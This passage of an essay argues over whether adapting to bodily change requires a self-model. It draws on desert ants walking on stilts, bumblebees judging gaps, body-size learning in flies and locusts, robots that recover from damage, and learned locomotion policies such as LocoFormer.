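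Boyle, in *Mirror Self Recognition and Self-Identification*, similarly distinguishes two kinds of thought about oneself. She thinks we can ascribe "subjective" first-person thoughts to most animals, but that only some can think of themselves objectively, as one object among others. In the usual test of mirror self-recognition, researchers mark an animal with dye on one eyebrow ridge and one ear, where it can see the marks only in a mirror, and count how often it touches them. Among primates, only the great apes provide compelling evidence that they recognise themselves. One study reported that macaques passed after extensive training, but other researchers dispute whether the macaques recognised themselves.

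Monkeys can learn to use mirrors without passing this test. In experiments by Shoji Itakura, Japanese macaques learned to guide their hands by a reflection, for example to press lighted keys in the right order, but they still failed tests of self-recognition. They could control their hands using an unfamiliar view of them, apparently without identifying the animal in the mirror as themselves. Boyle suggests that the objective kind of self-representation may help with planning and with imagining the past or future, so again it is more likely to be useful than necessary for flexibility in general.

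### Ships, slime moulds and speed

The philosopher Jenann Ismael, whose earlier work Hauser built on, gives a different reason for including the system in the model in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance* (2010). Her example is a ship, including its crew and instruments, that navigates by locating itself on a map. Each crew member follows a simple script, such as taking a reading and passing it on, and nobody has a plan for the whole ship. The officers use the readings to plot the ship's location on the map, compare it with the destination, choose a direction and order changes to the sails and rudder. New readings then show the effect of those orders, and the cycle starts again. Ismael calls this cycle a self-representational loop, and a system that steers by one *self-governing*.

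A termite colony, by contrast, is *self-organising*. It builds elaborate structures although each termite only responds in fixed ways to its immediate surroundings. Slime moulds are also self-organising. They usually live as separate cells, but when food is scarce they release a chemical called cAMP, which makes other cells release more of it. Each cell moves towards the highest concentration, so they gather in one place without a map of where they are.

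The hydra, a small freshwater animal, is a harder case for the third premise because it recovers from severe damage. If someone cuts a hydra in half, the upper half grows a new tail and the lower half grows a new head. Ismael explains that chemicals diffuse through the animal in different concentrations and switch genes on or off in each part. She allows that we might call a chemical field like this a distributed self-model. It differs from the ship's map because no process collects the information, separates the system's location from facts about the world, and combines it with stored knowledge. The cut is also not clearly novel for hydras, since they have evolved a way to regrow.

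Ismael's argument for explicit representation depends on how quickly the relevant features change. She calls the mapping from stimulus to response a *response function*. Conditioning can change this function, but only after sustained pressure from the environment, so it works best for features that change slowly. The location of a freely moving animal changes too quickly and unpredictably for conditioning to track, so she concludes that adapting to location "demands explicit representation".

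But an animal needs an internal record of its location only if different places look the same. A robot can turn left at a red door and right at a blue one without recording where it is. Ismael similarly notes in a footnote that behaviour can fit an animal's location because the stimulus changes from place to place. If the doors look identical, the robot needs an internal state that changes as it moves, but a count of the doors it has passed would be enough. We could call that count a very simple marker of position, but it requires no map or reasoning about goals.

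She accepts that self-governance needs a lot of computation, that only a small fraction of behaviour benefits from it, and that reflexes are often better at guiding fast movements. She describes Brooks's robots as extremely fast across a wide range of environments, but thinks they could not carry out complex plans without a self-representational loop.

Ismael also repeats the computer scientist Herbert Simon's observation that an ant's complicated path reflects the complexity of its surroundings, not of the ant. This describes desert ants poorly, because they can cross featureless ground and head straight for a nest they can't see. Their behaviour must therefore depend on something inside them.

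### Desert ants on stilts and stumps

The Saharan ant *Cataglyphis fortis* can wander more than 100 metres in search of food and then run straight home. According to *Walking on inclines*, it constantly updates a *home vector*, the direction and distance from its current position to the nest, so it doesn't need scent trails or landmarks. It gets directions from the sun's position and the polarisation of skylight.

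It was harder to explain how the ant measures distance. It could have judged distance by the energy it spent, but ants that carry heavy food home judge the distance as well as those that don't. Another idea, first proposed in 1904, was that ants have some kind of step counter. Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested this in 2006.

Researchers trained ants to walk 10 metres from their nest to a feeder along a narrow channel with plain grey walls and a floor of sand too fine for the ants to see the grains. They caught ants at the feeder, then glued stilts made from pig bristles to the legs of some and cut the legs of others down to stumps. They gave each ant some food and let it start home in a second, longer channel. An ant that thinks it has reached the nest turns round and starts to search back and forth, so the researchers used its first six turns to estimate where it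 expected the nest to be.

The researchers put the altered ants back in the nest and tested them again when the ants returned to the feeder on a later day. The table gives the median distance at which 25 ants in each group searched for the nest.

| Legs | Altered at the feeder | Altered before the outward trip |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m | – |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

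Ants whose legs changed halfway through the trip badly misjudged the distance home, but those that made the whole trip on altered legs were about as accurate as normal ants. A step counter would give the right result without the ants having to learn the length of their new legs. If the nest is a distance *D* from the feeder and each outward stride has length *a*, the ant takes *D*/*a* strides. If it takes the same number of strides home, each of length *b*, it travels *D* × *b*/*a*. When *a* and *b* are equal, the ant travels exactly *D*. Travelling 10 metres takes about 770 strides each way with a normal stride of about 13 millimetres, and about 1,160 on stumps, with a stride of 8.6 millimetres.

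This is good evidence against the general form of the third premise. The length of the ant's stride depends on its legs, but the ant can get home on legs of a new length without any information about that length. It needs this information only if its legs change between the outward and homeward trips, and then it gets the distance wrong.

A pure step counter doesn't account for all the results. The researchers filmed other ants, corrected for differences in body size and stride frequency, and predicted that ants on stilts would walk 31.5 per cent too far and ants on stumps would stop 27.7 per cent short. The actual errors were 50 and 43.6 per cent. *Optic flow*, the movement of the ground's image across the eyes, may have contributed. *Two distance memories in desert ants* describes separate mechanisms for strides and optic flow. An ant on stilts is further from the ground, so the image moves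 more slowly and the ant might underestimate how far it has gone. The researchers doubted that this effect was large, because they had chosen the sand to prevent it.

*Estimation of homing distance in desert ants* adds that the ants account for the length of their strides as well as the number, since strides vary with speed and load. But they still made errors when the researchers changed the length of their legs. This may be because ants sense the angle a leg swings through. The same angle covers more ground with a longer leg, so the ants would detect a change of speed but not the stilts.

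The experiment therefore suggests that ants convert leg movements into distance by a fixed rule, and it gives no sign that they model their legs. The home vector is harder to classify. It changes with every stride, guides the ant and can be wrong by five metres. Hauser would say that the ant has no self-model because it has no map with a marker, but his two formats contain the same information when there is only one landmark. "The nest is at (3, 4) from me" and "I am at (−3, −4) from the nest" each need one update per step. The home vector is therefore very close to a marker of position, and it may count as a self-model if the ant can correct it. In the test channel, the ants on stilts kept searching around the wrong place, but the later test suggests that an ant at least starts a new trip with a fresh vector.

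### Bumblebees at a narrow gap

An animal that has to fit through a gap can't ignore its own size. In *Bumblebees perceive the spatial layout of their environment*, Ravi, Siesenop and colleagues (2020) studied how bumblebees do this, because workers in the same colony vary widely in size. They trained foraging workers to fly through a tunnel 1.6 metres long and 30 centimetres wide and high, with gaps of various widths to pass through. The bees flew straight through a gap or turned sideways depending on its width relative to their own wingspan.

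Turning sideways helps because a bumblebee's body is only about half as long as its wingspan. A bee with a wingspan of 20 millimetres can fly straight through a 25-millimetre gap. A bee with a wingspan of 30 millimetres would hit the sides, but it is only about 15 millimetres long, so it can get through sideways. If every bee turned only at gaps below 25 millimetres, some larger bees would damage their wings and some smaller ones would turn unnecessarily.

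A bee could solve this problem by storing a figure for its wingspan and comparing it with the width of the gap. *Information Is Where You Find It*, by Ravi's co-author William Warren, describes another possibility. When you stand on level ground, the horizon crosses every upright object at the height of your eyes. If the gap between two posts is half as wide as the height at which the horizon crosses them, its width is half your eye height. You can therefore see how wide the gap is compared with your body without knowing the size of either in metres.

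To decide whether you fit through, you still need to relate this ratio to the width of your shoulders. If your shoulders are a quarter as wide as your eye height, your rule could be to turn when the ratio is below a quarter. But if you put on a bulky backpack, you may need to change the rule. Bumblebees can't use the horizon this way, because they fly at different heights and their obstacles need not stand on the ground. Warren infers that they must have some other information about gaps that is already scaled to their bodies.

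*Optic flow based spatial vision in insects* explains that bumblebees get information about a gap that seems too narrow by slowing down and moving from side to side in front of it. As they do so, the images of near edges move faster than those of distant ones. The same review mentions a simpler strategy in orchid bees, which use brightness to find their way through gaps in tropical rainforests. Flying towards the light requires no information about the bee's own body.

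Ravi and colleagues' results are good evidence of a calibrated parameter, a value that fits each bee's size. The value could be a stored wingspan or the point at which the bee turns. The results are weaker evidence of a self-model, because the experiment compared bees of different sizes and didn't test whether one bee could correct its behaviour after its size changed. The right value could come from growth, if whatever makes a bee larger also changes the point at which it turns. A bee could also learn the value from experience. *Bees exhibit behavioural flexibility to learned visual cues to prevent negative consequences* cites studies in which bees learned safe routes past transparent obstacles they could barely see. A better test would be to alter a bee's wingspan and measure whether, and for how long, the bee still turned at the old width.

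### Fruit flies and locusts that learn their size

The size of an adult fruit fly depends on its food and the temperature while it is a larva, so its genes can't specify that size in advance. *Integrative Biomimetics of Autonomous Hexapedal Locomotion*, a review, describes experiments on how flies of different sizes deal with gaps. A walking fly that comes to a gap estimates its width by eye and tries to climb across only if it has a chance of succeeding. Small flies with normal visual experience give up on gaps that their larger siblings still attempt. But flies that have just hatched, or that grew up in featureless surroundings, try to cross impossibly wide gaps, as if their initial estimate of their own size were "very large".

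The flies replace this estimate by walking. Each step makes the images of nearby edges shift across the eye, an effect called motion parallax. A larger fly takes longer steps, so the images shift further. The fly can therefore learn its size from how much the view changes as it walks, without practising climbing across gaps.

In *Drosophila acquires a long-lasting body-size memory from visual feedback* (2019), Tammo Krause and colleagues studied how long flies remember their body size. *Memory research* (2019), Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's announcement of the findings, reports that stress can disrupt the memory in the first two hours after training. *Fruit flies learn their body size once for an entire lifetime* (2019) adds that the memory becomes permanently accessible only 12 hours after training ends. From then on, it seems to last for life.

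The researchers also used a computer screen in the background to reduce the parallax, and Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz reports that these flies learned to underestimate their body size. This is much better evidence of an internal estimate than a comparison of large and small flies, because the researchers changed what the flies had learned without changing their bodies.

A young fly's estimate meets every part of the definition of a self-model. It represents the fly's size, affects whether the fly climbs, starts out wrong, and changes with experience. An older fly's estimate may be a calibrated parameter that can no longer change. This usually does no harm, since adult flies don't grow, but a fly that lost part of a leg might keep attempting gaps it could no longer cross.

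Locusts revise their estimate of their body size later in life. They grow suddenly when they moult, and *Self body-size perception in an insect* shows that they adjust their behaviour to their new size. After the final moult, a locust keeps its larval estimate until it has had some experience with its surroundings. Researchers could make the old estimate persist in an adult body by restricting this experience or using drugs.

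Of these insects, the locust provides the clearest evidence of a self-model. It has an internal estimate of its own size, which becomes wrong when it moults into an adult and which it corrects through experience. But the estimate represents only one feature of the body, and the locust could use it without being able to simulate how its legs move. Every adult locust has been through this moult, so evolution could have supplied the procedure for correcting the estimate. A sudden injury would be a harder test, since it could change the body in ways that a single figure for size can't represent.

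## Robots that recover from damage

In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Bongard, Zykov and Lipson describe a four-legged robot that builds a simulation of its whole body and revises the simulation after damage. The six-legged robot of Cully and colleagues recovers from a lost leg without detecting that the leg is missing. If both methods work, recovery doesn't require a model of the damaged body, though each robot might still rely on a self-model of some kind.

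### A robot that works out its own shape

The four-legged robot had eight motorised joints, a sensor on each joint, and two sensors that measured the tilt of its main body. Its program assumed eight limbs but not how they fitted together, so they might have formed a single chain or a branching tree. The robot worked out its shape in these steps:

1. It makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
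2. A search program produces 15 simulated bodies that could explain the recorded tilts.
3. The program tries out possible movements on all 15 bodies and picks the one for which their predictions differ most.
4. The robot makes that movement, adds the result to its records and returns to step 2.
5. After 16 movements, the program takes the most accurate simulated body and searches for a gait that carries it forward.
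6. The robot walks with that gait.

The third step reduces the number of movements the robot needs to make. Suppose one candidate body has a short right leg and another has a normal one. If both predict a tilt of 5 degrees when the left leg lifts, lifting it can't show which is right. If they predict 12 and 4 degrees when the right leg pushes down, the tilt measured after that push will be evidence against at least one of them.

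Bongard and colleagues compared this method with two that used random movements. In one, the robot made all 16 movements before the program built any models. In the other, it alternated random movements with modelling. They ran each method 30 times before the damage and 30 times after it, giving all three a similar amount of computation.

| Result | Random movements, then modelling | Random movements alternating with modelling | Movements chosen by disagreement |
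|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct layout | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average model error before damage | 9.6 cm | 9.7 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Average error in the damaged leg's length | 5.6 cm | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |

With only 30 runs per method, the difference between 13 and 8 correct layouts could easily be chance. The errors in centimetres are better evidence that choosing movements by disagreement helps. This method still got the layout wrong in 17 of 30 runs, and the robot had no direct way to check whether the layout was right. It could measure how far its 15 models disagreed, and runs with less disagreement tended to have smaller errors (a correlation of 0.425), so the researchers used the best model from the run with the least disagreement.

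They used that model to search for a gait 30 times and tried all 30 results on the real robot. These gaits generally moved it forward, whereas 30 random ones did not. The distances it travelled differed from the model's predictions, probably because friction and some symmetrical postures are hard to simulate.

The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The program started again from its best model, kept the layout of the limbs and changed only their lengths. It inferred that the leg was shorter and used the corrected model to find a different gait, and the robot continued to move forward.

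This robot clearly has a self-model, because the simulation represents its body, determines its gait, becomes inaccurate when the leg breaks, and changes in response to new evidence. Nobody had written a gait for a leg of that length. But the designers had allowed only for damage that changed the lengths of limbs, so none of the candidate bodies could have represented a jammed joint.

Bongard and colleagues thought that a robot without an internal model would need hundreds or thousands of physical tests to recover from damage. Bongard told Scientific American that nobody can assume a planetary rover will survive hundreds of thousands of trials, since it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. The argument is that recovery requires a model in practice. Bongard and colleagues accept that robots can produce simple, robust behaviour without one, and they doubt that animals have explicit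 simulations like their robot's.

### A robot that never diagnoses the fault

Cully and colleagues also wanted to avoid long physical searches, but they did most of the searching before the robot was damaged. A gait for their robot has 36 settings, each with 21 possible values, which allows about 4 × 10⁴⁷ gaits. They sorted gaits by the proportion of time that each of the six legs touches the ground. Rounding each proportion to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent gives a grid with 5⁶ = 15,625 cells.

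A program filled this grid using a simulation of the intact robot. It began with 400 random gaits. It then repeatedly copied a gait from the grid, altered some settings at random, and simulated the result for five seconds. The program stored the new gait in its cell if that cell was empty or held a slower one. After 40 million simulations, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, the grid held about 13,000 gaits and their predicted speeds.

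When the real robot's speed drops, it scores each gait by its predicted speed plus a small bonus for uncertainty, and tries the one with the highest score. It walks for five seconds, measures its progress with a depth camera, and updates the map. It repeats this until it has tried a gait that reaches at least 90 per cent of the highest speed it now predicts for any gait.

The update uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that here assumes that similar gaits have similar prediction errors. After one trial, the new prediction for another gait is approximately

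new prediction = old prediction + *k* × (measured speed − predicted speed of the tested gait),

where *k* is close to 1 for very similar gaits and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for a gait, but the damaged robot manages only 0.05. For a gait that differs by 25 percentage points in one leg's contact with the ground, *k* is about 0.75, so its predicted speed falls by 0.19. If the difference is 100 points, *k* is about 0.06 and the prediction falls by less than 0.02. One poor trial can therefore steer the robot away from a whole family of gaits.

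Cully and colleagues ran this procedure 40 times in each of six conditions. The table gives the median speeds in metres per second.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait the robot found |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg unpowered | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

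The robot took a median of 66 seconds to recover from damage, but the middle 90 per cent of runs took between 24 and 134 seconds and between 3 and 16 trials. The robot reached the limit of 20 trials without meeting its stopping rule in only two of the 240 runs.

The standard gait is a weak comparison because it was slower than the gait the robot selected even before the damage. The intact robot reached 0.32 metres per second, and it kept about two-thirds of that speed after losing one leg and about half after losing two.

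The map is a finite list of things the robot can do, not a contingency plan that pairs faults with responses. It can therefore help with a fault that nobody considered, if at least one stored gait still works. Cully and colleagues found the limit of this approach with a robotic arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. The arm reached the bin in every run with 12 of 14 kinds of damage, but in only 60 and 80 per cent of runs with the other two, because the postures it needed were not in the map.

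### Whether the six-legged robot has a self-model

Cully and colleagues say that their robot recovers "without requiring self-diagnosis", but it depends on a simulation of its own body. They weighed the real robot's parts and gave the simulated parts the same masses. The simulation always represents an intact robot on flat ground. The robot doesn't consult it after the damage, and nothing corrects it. It is therefore not a self-model in the sense used here, though it provided the robot's initial information.

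The map is a better candidate for a self-model. The robot uses the map's predicted speeds to choose a gait. Damage makes those predictions wrong, and the robot updates them after each trial. Whether the map is a self-model depends on whether the speed a gait will produce counts as a feature of the robot.

A robot's speed depends on the ground as well as on the robot, and the same procedure also adapts the robot's gait to slopes. A lower predicted speed therefore doesn't show whether the cause is the robot or its surroundings, and the cruise control's running total has the same limitation. One could still call the speed predictions a self-model, because a robot's abilities are features of the robot.

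The whole map contains more information about the body than any single prediction. When the robot lost its middle left leg, many of the gaits that still worked well were those that used that leg least. An observer could perhaps work out from this pattern which leg was missing. The robot chooses its next gait by comparing predictions, without inferring anything about the leg, so the pattern could be called a self-model only in an implicit sense.

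If every such record counted as a self-model, the third premise would be much easier to satisfy. A program that repeatedly chose between two levers and counted how often each produced a reward would then have a model of itself. It makes more sense to say that the robot has a corrected model of its own performance, but not of its damaged body.

The Gaussian process also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. This estimate resembles a model of the robot's own knowledge, but it doesn't show when the robot has been overconfident. It falls around every gait the robot tests, and a surprising failure lowers it just as much as an expected success.

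Cully and colleagues describe the simulator and the Gaussian process as "two forms of predictive models". Their robot is therefore a counterexample to the claim that recovery requires a model of the damage, but not to the second premise, that a system must work out its responses from predictions.

It also doesn't show that a robot can recover this quickly with no prior information about its body. When the researchers applied a standard version of the search directly to the 36 settings, without the map, it did not find working gaits. The robot could in principle have built a map of this size by walking, without the simulation, but 40 million trials at eight seconds each would take about ten years. Cully and colleagues note that a robot could discover the simulation automatically, as the four-legged robot did, so the two methods could be combined.

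### Finding out which parts are missing

Other engineers have continued to develop explicit diagnosis. Verma, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots*, trained a network to classify damage by comparing a damaged robot's sensor readings with those of a simulated healthy one. A second network then used this diagnosis to choose movements. The method diagnoses damage in a single trial, but only from a fixed list. The list covers two types of damage on at most two of six legs, which gives 73 classes (1 for no damage, 12 for one damaged leg and 60 for two). The first network will mislabel any fault outside the list, although the resulting gait might still work.

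*Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra, 2025) replaces the list of labels with a model whose parts can be removed. Each of the robot's six legs has three links. A link can't remain if the one above it is gone, so each leg can have zero to three links left, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 possible bodies.

The robot records the movements of its main body with one inexpensive motion sensor. If the body's tilt swings by more than 5 degrees for two seconds, the program registers damage. It then simulates ten possible bodies walking with the usual gait, keeps the five whose movements best match the recording, and replaces the rest with altered combinations of those five. It repeats this for 20 rounds.

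The program correctly identified the damaged legs in 16 of 18 tests, taking about nine and a half minutes on average. Both failures involved robots with one damaged leg. Farghdani and colleagues report that the program sometimes marked a healthy leg as damaged too, but never missed a damaged leg. It also correctly identified the damaged legs on a slope covered with sand and rocks.

The program was less reliable at counting the missing links. One reason is that a leg without its lower links may no longer reach the ground, so losing the rest of it hardly changes how the body tilts. Some of these errors may therefore matter little for walking, but Farghdani and colleagues didn't test this because their method produces a corrected model, not a new gait.

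Unlike the four-legged robot, theirs makes no exploratory movements, because these could cause further damage. The disadvantage is that the robot can use only the evidence from its limp, even if a different movement would distinguish between the remaining possibilities.

Lipson's group has also used vision for self-modelling, in a 2022 paper by Chen, Kwiatkowski, Vondrick and Lipson on visual models of a robot's whole body. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper as an example of how cameras can help robots monitor themselves continuously and adapt.

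### Sensing force with damaged parts

Avtges and colleagues distinguish *self-modelling*, in which a robot learns a model of its own dynamics, from *control-adaptation*, in which it finds an effective policy without first modelling its own configuration. They classify Bongard and colleagues' robot as self-modelling and Cully and colleagues' as control-adaptation. In their view, control-adaptation often relies on the damaged robot still resembling the simulation of the intact one. Self-modelling can handle very large changes but needs a lot of data.

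One method is a form of self-modelling for a soft robotic wrist. Six flexible plastic lattice tubes support the wrist, and a camera inside it measures how far it has moved. A trained network uses this movement to estimate the force on the wrist. If someone cuts a strut in one of the tubes, the same force moves the wrist by a different amount, so the estimates become wrong.

The researchers described damage to a tube by marking which of 54 possible cuts and burns it had. They trained the network on about six hours of measurements from intact and damaged tubes, then selected 30 varied examples of damage. For the same movement, the network estimates a different force for each example. After new damage, the program takes about a minute of measurements from an external force sensor and finds the weighted combination of the 30 estimates that best fits those measurements.

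For tubes with a single cut, this reduced the average error by 87 per cent. The researchers also mounted the wrist on a robot arm that had to slide along a curved surface using only the estimated forces. Before the damage, the arm stayed in contact for 85 per cent of the path. After one tube had been burned and another cut, it again stayed in contact for 85 per cent once the program had adapted. Without adaptation, it soon lost contact and could not finish.

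The weights meet the definition of a self-model because they represent how the damaged tubes respond to force, they guide the arm, and they change when they are wrong. They don't have to identify which strut is broken to qualify. The program also found new weights for tubes that had been cut and then glued, which the network had never trained on. Every strut was whole again, but the repairs had made the tubes stiffer or softer than before.

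Avtges and colleagues argue that control-adaptation can't work for a wrist that has to report forces. A walking robot can keep whatever gait turns out to be fast, but the wrist needs accurate information about how its own parts respond. A self-model is close to a logical requirement here, but only because the task is partly about the robot's own body.

### Nine trials without a map

Cully and colleagues' robot needed few trials partly because of its enormous map. In *Nine Trials to Recover*, Zhang (2026) tested how well simulated soft robots recover without such a map. Each robot is a grid of up to 25 blocks, some of which expand and contract rhythmically. A gait is a set of timings for these blocks. Zhang disabled a fifth of the moving blocks and gave each robot nine trials to find better timings.

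The search starts from the robot's old gait and keeps it as a fallback. The first three trials alter that gait's timings by increasing amounts. The search then uses a Gaussian process to estimate how well other gaits would do and to choose the remaining six trials. Zhang's benchmark provides a list of the disabled blocks, but the search compares only timings and scores, so it doesn't use a model of the body.

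Zhang tested 75 new bodies, each with two sets of disabled blocks. The search improved 69 of them under both kinds of damage, while random search improved 27. The difference appeared mainly after the first three trials, once the program could use its measurements to choose what to try next. This is further evidence that predictions help, even when they come from a few trials rather than a simulation of the robot.

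In the cases where damage had reduced a robot's score, the search recovered 66.3 per cent of the total loss. That figure may overstate recovery from damage. The original gaits were not the best available, so some of the improvement might have been possible without any damage. One damaged robot travelled about 35 block widths after adapting, compared with 21 when it was intact.

In a separate test, Zhang removed a tenth of each robot's blocks, and the search improved 71 of 75 bodies. These results weaken the claim that a robot without a self-model needs hundreds of trials. But the robots were simple, they started each trial afresh, and a bad trial couldn't break them, as it might break a real robot on a cliff.

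### Using the same model for another task

One correction to a self-model can help with many tasks, an advantage that these walking tests hardly measure. If a robot learns that its front leg is now 10 centimetres shorter, it can use that fact to walk, turn, climb or push a box. A robot that has only learned which gaits are fast may have to start again when it needs to turn.

Cully and colleagues' robot arm started with a map of postures for reaching any part of its working area, so the researchers could use the same map for different bins. After damage, the arm corrected its predictions of how close each posture would bring it to one particular bin. Those corrections would not apply directly to a bin somewhere else. If the arm had a corrected model of its joints, it could calculate how to reach either bin.

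Such reuse matters most for robots with many tasks and long working lives. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* that a humanoid robot must update its body model as its hardware wears out, is damaged or is upgraded. The experiments support this advice for general-purpose robots, but they do not support the claim that a robot must update its body model to recover a single ability, such as walking forward.

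The table compares what the methods represent and what they need in order to adapt.

| Method | What it represents | Simulation before damage | Trials after damage | Damage handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard and colleagues | Layout and lengths of the limbs | Candidate bodies, inferred from the robot's own movements | 16 movements to correct the model | Part of one leg missing |
| Cully and colleagues | Predicted speeds of about 13,000 gaits | 40 million trials of the intact robot | Median of 8 | One leg shortened or unpowered, or up to two legs missing |
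| Verma and colleagues | Type of damage, from a fixed list | Many runs of healthy and damaged robots | 1 for diagnosis | Up to two damaged limbs, in simulation |
| Farghdani and colleagues | Which links of each leg remain | No stored map; simulates candidate bodies after damage | 1 recorded walk | One or two legs wholly or partly missing; no new gait |
| Avtges and colleagues | How damaged tubes respond to force | None; about six hours of physical measurements | About a minute of measurements | Cuts, burns and repairs; restores force sensing |
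| Zhang | Predicted scores of different timings | No stored map; starts from the old gait | 9 | Disabled or missing blocks, in simulation |

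## Learned policies that adapt to unfamiliar bodies and tasks

Most of the robots that recovered from damage used a recovery procedure written by engineers, such as trying out stored gaits or searching for a simulated body that fitted the evidence. Some trained networks adapt without such a procedure. They turn sensor readings into motor commands and change how a robot walks within seconds of a fault. Nobody gave them a model of the robot's body, so they are the best examples to support the view that learning can substitute for a self-model.

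### How a network with fixed weights can adapt

Engineers can train a single network in simulation to control many different robots. Each episode uses a robot picked at random, and the network gets no information about which one. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward across all the robots. A long-legged robot and a short-legged one need different movements, so the network can do well with both only if its commands depend on what has happened earlier in the episode. Training therefore produces a network that uses recent experience to adjust its commands while its weights stay fixed, which is how in-context adaptation works.

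For example, suppose that one robot in ten has a weak motor. A robot with a weak motor stumbles on any given step with probability 0.8, and a robot with a sound motor stumbles with probability 0.1. After one stumble, the probability that the motor is weak rises from 0.1 to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47.

If the robot stumbles again on the next step, the same calculation starts from 0.47 and gives 0.88.

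Suppose the normal gait covers 10 centimetres per step with a sound motor but only 2 with a weak one, while a cautious gait covers 6 with either. The normal gait covers more distance on average when the probability of a weak motor is below 0.5. The robot should therefore keep its normal gait after the first stumble and change to the cautious one after the second. A network rewarded for distance would tend to learn this switch without anyone programming a probability into it. It could do so with one number in its memory, because each stumble multiplies the odds of a weak motor by 8 and each clean step multiplies them by 2/9.

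If the network's memory held only the latest step, the probability would never rise above 0.47, and the robot would never change its gait.

The population of training robots also matters because the three starting figures come from it. If slippery floors had also caused stumbles in training, two stumbles would be weaker evidence of a weak motor. If training had included only sound and weak motors, the network would not have been trained to recognise a missing leg, though the cautious gait might still happen to help.

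### LocoFormer

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a network in this way on about 100,000 computer-generated robots. They work at Skild AI, a robotics company, so these are the company's own results. The robots had two or four legs, with or without wheels, and varied in their joints, masses, centres of mass and other properties. None was a copy of a robot on the market.

LocoFormer is a transformer, a network that can refer back to individual earlier moments instead of compressing the past into a running summary. A six-layer network of this design can draw on up to 896 earlier time steps, or about 18 seconds. Liu and colleagues also rewarded LocoFormer for how it performed over several attempts with the same robot, and its memory carried over from one attempt to the next. An early fall could therefore be worthwhile if it led to better walking later.

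The researchers tested LocoFormer on simulations of ten real robots that it had not encountered in training, using 1,000 environments with rough ground for each robot. The score measures how far the robot got towards a target, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Average score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer with no practice | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer after five seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Network told its body's dimensions, with a short memory | 0.78 |
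| Recurrent network trained in the same way as LocoFormer | 0.37 |
| Separate network trained on each robot | 0.99 |

The network that scored 0.78 had a correct description of its body but a memory of only 64 time steps, a little over a second. LocoFormer differed in both respects, so the gap between their scores doesn't establish that a good memory helps more than knowledge of one's own body. A fairer comparison would have given both networks the long memory. The description also covered only the body's geometry, leaving out masses and motor strengths, which the tests varied heavily. Much of the gap comes from TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankle joints, on which the network with the description scored 0.07 and LocoFormer scored 0.87. On the four-legged A1, the network with the description did slightly better, by 0.93 to 0.92.

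The description was not a self-model in the sense used here, because the network received it from outside and could not correct it.

The recurrent network's low score shows that memory alone is not enough for adaptation. The network had the same training as LocoFormer and could in principle have retained the information it needed, but it did not learn to do so reliably.

Liu and colleagues then ran LocoFormer on real robots and changed their bodies:

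- They locked one knee of a four-legged robot while it was walking. It tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on the other three legs after two or three seconds.
- They attached stilts to a robot's legs, making them much longer relative to its body than any in training. It took a few unsteady steps before it walked steadily.
- They removed a robot's lower legs. At first it stepped on the spot, but later it found that it could move forwards by swinging its thighs widely. Liu and colleagues put the delay at 7 to 8 seconds in one place and at tens of seconds in another.
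- They locked the wheels of a rolling robot, which started to walk. When they unlocked the wheels, it went back to rolling.
- They ran a robot on two legs with no ankle motors. It fell on its first attempt but walked stably on its third.

Several of these bodies were new to both the network and its designers. For instance, the generator never made a three-legged robot. But Liu and colleagues don't report how many times they tried each change or how often the robot failed, so their demonstrations show that such recoveries can happen but not how often to expect them. The 240 recorded runs of Cully's six-legged robot do provide an estimate of that frequency.

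If the demonstrations are typical, LocoFormer recovers much faster than the six-legged robot, which usually needed about a minute. This is partly because most of the computation was done in advance, as it was for the six-legged robot's map of gaits. Training LocoFormer took about 500 times as much computation as training a network for one robot.

LocoFormer casts doubt on the second premise, that a system must work out its responses from a model of what would happen. It outputs target joint positions, and no component predicts the robot's next state and compares alternatives. Liu and colleagues write that LocoFormer "detects" the locked wheels because its commands no longer have the same effect. That wording suggests that it compares expected and actual results, but the demonstration shows only that the robot changed its gait.

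### Connections that change during use

LocoFormer's weights stay fixed while it adapts. Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, studied networks whose weights keep changing as they run. After each step, the connection between neurons *i* and *j* changes by

Δ*w* = *η*(*A* *oᵢ* *oⱼ* + *B* *oᵢ* + *C* *oⱼ* + *D*),

where *oᵢ* and *oⱼ* are the activities of the two neurons. If *η* is 0.1, *A* is 1 and the other coefficients are zero, activities of 0.5 and 0.8 strengthen the connection by 0.04. The network for one robot had 4,352 connections, each with its own five coefficients, so training had to set 21,760 numbers. The connections themselves started each run at small random values.

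This arrangement resembles Turing's proposed learning machine, in which a fixed procedure changes lesser rules. But Turing's machine responds to reward and punishment, and this network receives neither after training. Each connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, with no signal indicating whether the robot is walking well.

Leung and colleagues compared the plastic network with an ordinary fixed network and a recurrent one on a six-legged robot modelled on a dung beetle. All three learned to walk in simulation. On the real robot, the fixed and recurrent networks barely moved in 20 seconds, while the best plastic network walked at about 7 centimetres per second. Training used a single simulated robot on flat ground, without the variation that prepared LocoFormer for real machines. The result is therefore good evidence that plasticity can make up for a lack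 of varied training, but not that it works better than varied training.

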